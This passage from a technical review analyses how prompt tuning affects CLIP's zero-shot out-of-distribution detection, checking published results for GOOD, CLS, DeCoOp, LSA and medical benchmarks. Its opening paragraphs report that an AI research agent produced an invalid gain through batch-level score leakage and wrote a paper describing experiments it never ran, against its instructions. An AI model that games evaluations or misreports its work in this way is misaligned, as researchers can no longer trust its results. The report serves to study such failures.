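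In the work on GL-MCM, the agent also found improvements that were plainly invalid. It normalised the scores within each batch, but the usual test code feeds in ID and OOD images in separate batches, so the normalisation gave the detector information about which kind of image it was scoring. Any method that learns from batches of test images, including TTL, therefore needs a test stream that mixes ID and OOD images.

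The final LoCoOp paper had faults that a reader could not detect from the text. It described auxiliary experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this, and drew conclusions from a figure that did not support them. An automated reviewer gave it 6 out of 10. Two other versions scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the team chose this one because the others contained more false numbers and claims. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer agents could do on the same task.

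## Does tuning cost CLIP its zero-shot generality?

Tuning fits the prompts to one list of classes and a few photographs of each. A loss of generality could show up on three kinds of test image: unfamiliar images unlike those in the standard benchmark, images of classes the user adds after tuning, and images of the original classes in another style, such as a cartoon dog.

### Harder kinds of unfamiliar image

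Li and colleagues, whose method GOOD is meant to preserve what untuned CLIP can do, ran five tests that are harder than the standard benchmark. Two pair a group of 10 ImageNet classes with a group of 20, as Zeng and colleagues did. The other three use ImageNet-1K as the ID data and take OOD images from SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories.

| FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Untuned CLIP, MCM | LoCoOp | GOOD |
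|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 5.60 / 98.86 | 28.20 / 92.75 | 5.70 / 98.60 |
| ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 11.90 / 97.68 | 34.40 / 92.34 | 16.10 / 97.66 |
| SSB-hard | 88.77 / 64.41 | 90.27 / 63.16 | 88.78 / 64.41 |
| NINCO | 79.24 / 74.10 | 82.54 / 69.19 | 79.19 / 74.10 |
| OpenImage-O | 41.42 / 91.84 | 45.12 / 90.73 | 41.43 / 91.84 |
| Average | 45.39 / 85.38 | 56.11 / 81.63 | 46.24 / 85.32 |

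LoCoOp's FPR95 is worse than untuned CLIP's on every test, by 10.7 points on average. The two small tests account for 84% of that gap. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, LoCoOp is only 1.5 points worse on SSB-hard, 3.3 on NINCO and 3.7 on OpenImage-O.

The results on the small tests are also the least certain. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the Mambo paper, reports an FPR95 of 15.67% for LoCoOp with ImageNet-10 as the ID data and 5.73% with ImageNet-20. The average, 10.70%, is close to the 11.60% that Zeng and colleagues found and far below the 31.30% in GOOD's table. Replacing GOOD's figures with Mambo's reduces LoCoOp's average loss over the five tests from 10.7 points to 2.5.

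GOOD's runs used 16 images per class and Mambo's used four. GOOD's table also seems to use plain MCM, whereas LoCoOp normally uses GL-MCM. The choice of score probably does not explain the gap, because switching GOOD's own prompts from MCM to GL-MCM raised FPR95 on one small test from 5.70% to 10.60% and lowered it on the other from 16.10% to 9.90%, so the changes nearly cancel out. Training may be unstable because LoCoOp has to fit 8,192 parameters from only 160 images, 16 for each of ten classes.

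The Mambo paper also tests near-OOD detection, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and NINCO as the OOD data. The tuned detectors score close to chance, with an AUROC of 49.27% for LoCoOp, 51.05% for SCT, 50.18% for Local-Prompt and 52.39% for Mambo. All four accept about 90% of the OOD images as ID.

These figures contradict GOOD's for the same method. If LoCoOp's FPR95 is 90.27% on SSB-hard and 82.54% on NINCO, it would have to be 100.7% on ImageNet-O for the three to average 91.18%, which is impossible. The AUROC on ImageNet-O would have to be about 15%, meaning that LoCoOp ranks the unfamiliar image above the familiar one about 85% of the time.

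This table and the equally impossible results for OpenImage-O both come from the OpenOOD benchmark, and one version of that benchmark could explain them. That version includes corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes among the ID test images. Such images tend to score low, which lowers the threshold and lets more unfamiliar images through. Nothing in the Mambo paper confirms that it used this version. The table also has no row for untuned CLIP, so even if the figures are right, they do not show that tuning caused the failure.

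### GOOD: a penalty for moving away from untuned CLIP

GOOD trains with LoCoOp's loss and adds a penalty when the tuned model's outputs differ from untuned CLIP's. For one image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GOOD}} = (1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoCoOp}} + \lambda\,u\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big|f_m - f^{0}_m\big|,$$

where $f_m$ is the tuned model's logit for class $m$ (the similarity divided by the temperature), $f^0_m$ is untuned CLIP's logit, $u$ is untuned CLIP's highest class probability and $\lambda = 0.3$. If tuning changes an image's similarities by 0.02 on average, its logits change by 2 at a temperature of 0.01. With $u = 0.9$, the penalty is then 0.54, while the classification loss counts at only a tenth of its value.

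Using logits matters when reproducing the method. Probabilities over 1,000 classes differ by at most 2 in total, so a penalty on them could never exceed 0.0006 and would do almost nothing.

The weights resemble SCT's, but SCT uses the probability of the image's true class, whereas $u$ is the probability of the class untuned CLIP rates most likely. If untuned CLIP assigns 90% probability to "malamute" for a photograph labelled "husky", GOOD mostly ignores the label and trains the prompts to repeat the mistake.

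Li and colleagues support the penalty with a bound on the tuned model's error. They measure the distance between two models by total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The error of a tuned model $f$ is its distance on test images from the ideal answer $P$, which puts all the probability on the true class of an ID image and spreads it evenly for an OOD image. With untuned CLIP as $g$, the proof reaches

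$$\text{error}(f) \le \text{TV}_{\text{train}}(f, P) + \text{TV}_{\text{train}}(g, f) + \text{TV}_{\text{test}}(g, f) + d + c.$$

The term $d$ depends on $g$ and on the best possible model, and $c$ is a constant, so neither changes with $f$. Every step so far uses the triangle inequality correctly. The bound rises when $f$ fits the training images badly and when it drifts from untuned CLIP, which seems to justify balancing a good fit against staying close to untuned CLIP.

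But the same triangle inequality shows that this bound is always lowest for untuned CLIP, because on the training images the distance from $g$ to $P$ can't exceed the distance from $g$ to $f$ plus the distance from $f$ to $P$. For example, suppose tuning reduces CLIP's training error from 0.35 to 0.28 and moves the model by 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on test images. Leaving out $d$ and $c$, the bound is 0.35 for untuned CLIP and 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.50 for the tuned model.

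The published theorem has one more step, which uses Pinsker's inequality to replace the training error with $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As printed, this divergence is infinite for any ID image unless the model gives its true class a probability of exactly 1. Swapping the two arguments fixes the problem and turns the divergence into the ordinary cross-entropy. A tuned model can then have a smaller bound than untuned CLIP, but only because Pinsker's inequality overestimates untuned CLIP's error. The theorem also counts drift on the test images, including unfamiliar ones, while the penalty acts only on training images.

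In the ablation, the penalty without the weights cut the average FPR95 on the five harder tests from 56.11% to 45.77%, almost the level of untuned CLIP. Adding the weights brought no further gain there, but it lowered FPR95 on the standard benchmark from 40.33% to 38.34% in the one-shot setting. At 16 shots, the full method's FPR95 on the standard benchmark under GL-MCM is 28.83%, close to LoCoOp's 29.39%. Li and colleagues describe the method's ID accuracy as superior, but it is 70.3%, compared with 71.4% for LoCoOp and 72.1% for CoOp.

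On the harder sets SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O, GOOD has the same AUROC as untuned CLIP to two decimal places. This is suspicious because, on the standard benchmark, 16-shot GOOD with MCM has an FPR95 of 39.22% on Textures, far below untuned CLIP's 57.77%. A model that had changed this much would almost certainly differ from untuned CLIP on OpenImage-O too. The results on the harder sets may therefore come from a run in which the prompts hardly changed. In that case, GOOD avoids the loss by changing little, and the table does not show one model that both improves on the standard benchmark and keeps CLIP's results on the harder sets.

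Another experiment penalized drift from POMP, a set of prompts tuned on ImageNet-21K, instead of from untuned CLIP. The average FPR95 on the standard benchmark fell from 32.12% to 28.92%, while POMP alone reached 30.15%. The penalty can only preserve what the reference model already has, and POMP's prompts have adapted to far more classes.

Switching the score from MCM to GL-MCM improved GOOD more than tuning did on the harder sets, cutting its FPR95 from 79.19% to 72.57% on NINCO and from 41.43% to 34.59% on OpenImage-O. If GOOD's prompts are nearly untuned, its GL-MCM figures also give a rough baseline for the tuned detectors that the FA paper scored with GL-MCM. On NINCO, CoOp (72.04%) would be about level with untuned CLIP, LoCoOp (75.16%) slightly worse and FA (65.61%) clearly better. The numbers come from different groups, but they suggest that the harm from tuning depends on the method.

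### Half of the classes as the unfamiliar ones

Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, report the results most favourable to tuning. For each of 11 datasets, they tuned on half of the classes and treated the other half as unfamiliar. A detector tuned on half of the aircraft models, for example, has to reject the other half. They also tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They tuned eight kinds of prompt, each with three random seeds.

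The average AUROC over these 13 tasks is 71.03% for untuned CLIP with MCM, 80.87% for 16-shot LoCoOp with GL-MCM and 81.55% for NegPrompt. PromptSRC, a tuning method designed to adapt CLIP without forgetting, does better than all three, even with the raw maximum similarity as its score. The table shows its results on six of the tasks.

| AUROC (%) | Untuned CLIP, MCM | PromptSRC, raw maximum |
|---|---|---|
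| Aircraft models | 28.07 | 64.57 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 50.97 | 80.02 |
| Stanford-Cars | 62.88 | 93.84 |
| ImageNet | 78.38 | 94.66 |
| Caltech-101 | 85.85 | 84.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.35 | 91.17 |
| Average of all 13 | 71.03 | 85.09 |

Tuning brought the largest gains where untuned CLIP did worst. Untuned CLIP ranked unfamiliar aircraft models above familiar ones most of the time, so tuning could do little harm there. On Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10, where untuned CLIP already did well, the tuned model did slightly worse.

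The comparison changes the score along with the prompts, and it has no row for untuned CLIP with the raw maximum. Ming and Li found that the raw maximum beats MCM on fine-grained classes, so some of the 31-point gain on cars probably comes from the change of score. On ImageNet, NegLabel does as well as the tuned model without training, reaching 94.72% by adding words unrelated to the classes.

Jung and colleagues designed their own score, the Contrastive Logit Score (CLS), for prompts that someone has already tuned. It passes the learned context vectors through the text encoder without any class name, which gives one generic text vector $t_0$. The score is

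$$S_{\text{CLS}}(x) = \max_m s_m - \beta\,\cos(x, t_0), \qquad \beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(\cos(x,t_0),\ \max_m s_m\big)}{\operatorname{var}\big(\cos(x,t_0)\big)}.$$

$\beta$ is the slope of a line that predicts an image's highest class similarity from its generic similarity. The covariance and variance come from the training images, so estimating $\beta$ requires no OOD images. CLS measures how far an image lies above or below the line.

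Suppose three training images have generic similarities of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 and highest class similarities of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34. Then $\beta$ is 2, and all three score −0.10. An unfamiliar image with a generic similarity of 0.21 and a highest class similarity of 0.28 scores −0.14. CLS ranks it below all three training images, even though its highest class similarity is above that of the first.

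CLS did better than the raw maximum in 100 of 104 combinations of dataset and tuning method. LoCoOp gained most. Its average AUROC rose from 77.55%, the lowest of the eight methods, to 81.74%, while CoOp's rose from 80.74% to 81.84%. This is probably because LoCoOp's softmax losses do not constrain the overall level of the similarities, so the raw maximum partly reflects how well an image matches text in general. MCM removes this effect by comparing the best class with the average class, and CLS removes it with a single generic prompt, so CLS with LoCoOp's prompts is only about a point better than GL-MCM.

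Jung and colleagues also report that tuned detectors do far better than untuned CLIP on the four standard OOD sets, with an AUROC of 98.13% for LoCoOp and 90.82% for MCM, which uses CLIP without tuning. But the MCM result comes from another paper that used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the tuned models seem to cover only half of them. LoCoOp's AUROC with all 1,000 classes is 93.52%, so most of the gap probably comes from using fewer classes.

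### Classes that had no training images

A shop that tunes a detector on photographs of its products will eventually add a product. With untuned CLIP, it only needs to add the new product's name. Open-vocabulary OOD detection tests whether a tuned detector can also accept images of a new class when given its name but no training images.

Methods that share their context vectors across classes can at least build a prompt for a new class name. LSN learns separate negative prompts for every class, so it would need images of the new class first. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GOOD) tested how well NegPrompt's two shared templates transfer. They tuned on images from only the first tenth of the ID classes, then gave the detector the names of all the ID classes. Besides the standard benchmark, they used four harder splits of ImageNet, such as hunting dogs against other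 four-legged animals. The table gives average FPR95.

| FPR95 (%) | Standard, all classes tuned | Standard, a tenth tuned | Hard splits, all classes tuned | Hard splits, a tenth tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 38.94 | 45.28 | 24.14 | 37.36 |
| LoCoOp | 28.66 | 37.09 | 34.15 | 42.52 |
| NegPrompt | 23.01 | 25.86 | 8.18 | 13.36 |

Untuned CLIP with MCM has an FPR95 (lower is better) of 42.74% on the standard benchmark and 25.83% on the hard splits. CoOp tuned on a tenth of the classes is worse by 2.5 and 11.5 points, respectively. LoCoOp still beats MCM on the standard benchmark, but not untuned GL-MCM, which reaches 35.47%. The losses are larger on the hard splits, where a tenth of the classes is very few. One split has 100 ID classes, so the method trains on only ten.

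LoCoOp's average of 34.15% on the hard splits, with all classes tuned, contains an impossible result. On the split with 100 ID classes, the table lists an FPR95 of 41.44% and an AUROC of 98.83%. If a detector has to accept 41.44% of the OOD images before it accepts 95% of the ID images, its AUROC can't be higher than

$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.4144 = 97.9\%.$$

The FPR95 was probably 4.14%. With that correction, LoCoOp's average is 24.8%, about the same as for untuned CLIP and CoOp. Tuning therefore hurts performance on the hard splits when most classes have no training images, but hardly at all when every class has some.

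NegPrompt keeps most of its advantage. Its negative prompts contain the class name, so a new class should get suitable negative prompts too. But its ID accuracy is surprisingly high. After tuning on a tenth of the classes, NegPrompt classifies 71.9% of all ImageNet images correctly, against 72.1% with all classes and 67.0% for untuned CLIP, even though CoOp's prompts usually lose accuracy on classes outside their training set. If Li and colleagues tuned the class prompts on all classes and only the negative templates on a tenth, the comparison with the other two methods favored NegPrompt.

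### Known and new classes in one test

The usual test of transfer measures accuracy on tuned and new classes separately and combines the two in a harmonic mean. A real system isn't told which group an image belongs to, so *DeCoOp* (Zhou et al., 2024) tests on both groups mixed together. It shows that a method can raise the harmonic mean and still lower accuracy on the mixture, because the separate tests don't penalise confusing a new class with a tuned one.

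On Stanford-Cars, CoOp's prompts were worse than untuned CLIP both at separating new car models from those used in tuning and at telling the new models apart. Zhou and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC with MSP, a score that often gets worse after cross-entropy training, so the drop might be smaller with MCM.

Their remedy starts from an identity. If an image of class $y$ belongs to group $k$ (tuned or new), then

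$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\log P(k \mid x) - \log P(y \mid k, x).$$

The first term on the right measures how well the model recognises the group, which is a form of OOD detection. The second measures how well it tells classes apart within the group. If a photograph of a new car gets a probability of 0.6 for the new group and 0.8 for the correct car model within that group, the total loss is 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73.

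Zhou and colleagues use untuned CLIP to decide whether an image belongs to one of the tuned classes. If it does, they classify it with the tuned prompts, and otherwise with untuned CLIP. Let $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ be upper bounds on untuned CLIP's losses in choosing the group and in classifying within it. Suppose tuning reduces the second bound by $\Delta$ for tuned classes, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the images. The bound on the total loss then falls from $\epsilon + \delta$ to $\epsilon + \delta - \alpha\Delta$. With half the images in the tuned group and $\Delta = 0.3$, it falls by 0.15. Reducing the upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss, but it is a reason to keep both models.

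The full method, DeCoOp, also trains the detector. It splits the tuned classes into a part that stays known and a part that plays the role of new classes, and it trains a detector on the known part with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \max\big(0,\ \gamma + H_{\text{known}} - H_{\text{new}}\big).$$

$H_{\text{known}}$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ are the average entropies of the class probabilities on the known and pretend-new images. The second term is zero when $H_{\text{new}}$ is at least $\gamma$ higher than $H_{\text{known}}$. At $\gamma = 0.4$, known and new entropies of 0.5 and 1.2 make the term zero, while 0.5 and 0.7 make it 0.2. Several detectors train on different splits so that every class is treated as new at least once, and each detector has a separate classifier alongside it.

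The pretend-new images are also surrogate outliers, but unlike background patches they show whole objects similar to the known classes. DeCoOp also uses them to estimate the rejection threshold without any outside images. It picks the value that best separates the known from the pretend-new images for each detector, then averages these values. On 11 datasets, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy about 2% higher than the best earlier method on the mixed test. The setting is easier than ordinary OOD detection in one respect, because the system knows the names of the new classes at test time and can compare images with prompts for them.

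### Familiar objects in another style

A classifier with a class for dogs should probably accept a cartoon dog. Most OOD tests don't check this, because all their ID images are photographs like those in the training set. Full-spectrum OOD detection adds ID images from other domains. In OpenOOD's version for ImageNet, these are ImageNet-C (photographs with artificial corruptions), ImageNet-R (other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh collection of photographs). The detector has to accept all of them and still reject unfamiliar classes.

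Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that CLIP's similarity scores for ID images in a changed style overlap heavily with its scores for OOD images. Their method, LSA, tries to separate the two by training on artificial image features:

1. It computes the mean and the covariance of CLIP's image features for every class, and treats the class as a Gaussian distribution.
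2. It draws many random features from each Gaussian, then keeps the one with the highest probability density as a typical example of the class and the one with the lowest density as a surrogate outlier.
3. It trains separate context vectors for every class, together with OOD prompts that contain no class name, on these features and on 16 real images per class. The typical examples should match the class prompts, and the outliers should match the OOD prompts.

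Lu and colleagues argue that features near the centre of a class should vary less with style than those at the edge. This reasoning is weaker in high dimensions, where nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the centre. In 512 dimensions, that distance is about 22.6 standard deviations. Among 1,000 samples, the closest would be about 20 standard deviations away and the farthest about 25, so the "typical" example is hardly more central than the outlier.

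LSA scores an image by subtracting one energy score from another:

$$S_{\text{LSA}}(x) = \log\sum_{m}\exp(s_m) - \log\sum_{n}\exp(o_n),$$

where $s_m$ is the similarity to class prompt $m$ and $o_n$ the similarity to OOD prompt $n$. At this temperature of 1, and with similarities as small as CLIP's, the difference is nearly the average similarity to the class prompts minus the average similarity to the OOD prompts, plus a constant. With 1,000 classes, a similarity 0.10 higher for the right class adds only about 0.0001 to the score. This may be why Lu and colleagues introduce a different score for near-OOD images, based on the best-matching class. A user would not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

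According to Lu and colleagues, LSA beats earlier methods on near-OOD images by 15.26% on one full-spectrum benchmark and 18.88% on the other. These gains are weak evidence about the few-shot setting, because LSA estimates its Gaussians from the full training set. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, and 16 images per class are too few to determine them.

LSA was also built for changes of style, so its results can't show what happens to an ordinary tuned detector. Prompt tuning doesn't change CLIP's image features, so a loss on cartoon dogs, for example, could come only from the class prompts, which may move towards what the training photographs have in common. But in the closest evidence, Zhang et al. report that LAPT's tuned prompts work better than handwritten ones when the style of ID images changes. A direct test would run untuned CLIP, CoOp and LoCoOp with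 the same scoring function on ImageNet-1K and on the three altered sets.

### Unknown diseases

Medical images are much further from ImageNet photographs, and a detector that accepts an unknown disease as a known one could do real harm. Yan, Guan and colleagues, in *Global and Local Vision-Language Alignment*, tested CLIP-based detectors on three medical tasks. Skin40 has 40 skin diseases as ID classes and 158 others as OOD classes. RFMiD6 has six eye conditions as ID and six others as OOD, and ISIC8 has eight classes of magnified skin images as ID and a different collection of skin photographs as OOD. Each method had 8 or 16 images per class.

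Their own method keeps the prompt "a photo of [disease]", adds symptom descriptions from a language model, and adjusts the text vectors of the prompt and descriptions to the training images. From each image, it selects the 50 patches that best match the disease and the 50 that match it worst. A contrastive loss draws together patches of the same disease and treats the worst matches from all images as one extra class. Unlike the prompt-tuning methods, the method also trains the last layer of the image encoder.

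Every method performs poorly. On Skin40 with 16 images per class, the full method has an FPR95 of 78.26% and an AUROC of 71.12%, and it outperforms CoOp, Tip-Adapter, LoCoOp and SCT on all three tasks. Without its four components, FPR95 is 87.06% and AUROC is 63.70%. The background patches contribute little. Adding the contrastive loss to the descriptions and their adjustment lowers FPR95 from 85.34% to 83.40% and raises AUROC from 67.15% to 67.51%. Giving more weight to relevant image regions when matching images to descriptions improves both metrics more, bringing them to the full method's results.

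A possible reason for the small effect is that healthy skin in medical images looks much the same around a known disease as around an unknown one. A model that learns to treat this skin as unfamiliar therefore learns nothing about how the diseases differ. The study shows that few-shot detectors are not ready for this use, but because it has no result for untuned CLIP, it doesn't show whether tuning made them better or worse.

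### When the loss is likely to matter

There is a good case that the loss is small. Prompt tuning does not change CLIP's image features, and Ming and Li found that it changes the angles between class prompts and images by only a few degrees. When the training set includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even LoCoOp loses less than four points on the harder sets, and the tuned detectors do better on average across Jung and colleagues' 13 tasks. However, a few degrees is a large part of CLIP's narrow range of similarities, and tuning brings no gain on some of the 13 tasks.

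The size of the training set probably matters more than the number of shots. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp has about two images for every parameter it trains on ImageNet-1K, but only one for every 51 parameters on ImageNet-10. Untuned CLIP is also nearly perfect on the small tests, so tuning can do little except make it worse. Tuning helps on satellite images and aircraft models, where untuned CLIP is at or below chance and a few labelled images teach it a distinction it lacks.

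Tuning therefore suits a long, fixed list of classes with images for each, or a subject that CLIP handles badly. Untuned prompts suit a short list of everyday objects. They also suit a list that keeps growing, unless the tuning method transfers to new classes, as NegPrompt seems to.

The same system can use tuned prompts for some purposes and untuned prompts for others. Tuning leaves both encoders unchanged, so restoring the original prompts restores untuned CLIP exactly. Keeping both sets of class vectors adds only one more comparison per class for each image. The system can then reject out-of-distribution images with the untuned prompts and classify the rest with the tuned ones, much as Zhou and colleagues propose. This loses any improvement in rejection from tuning, which on ImageNet-1K is mostly a better result on Textures.
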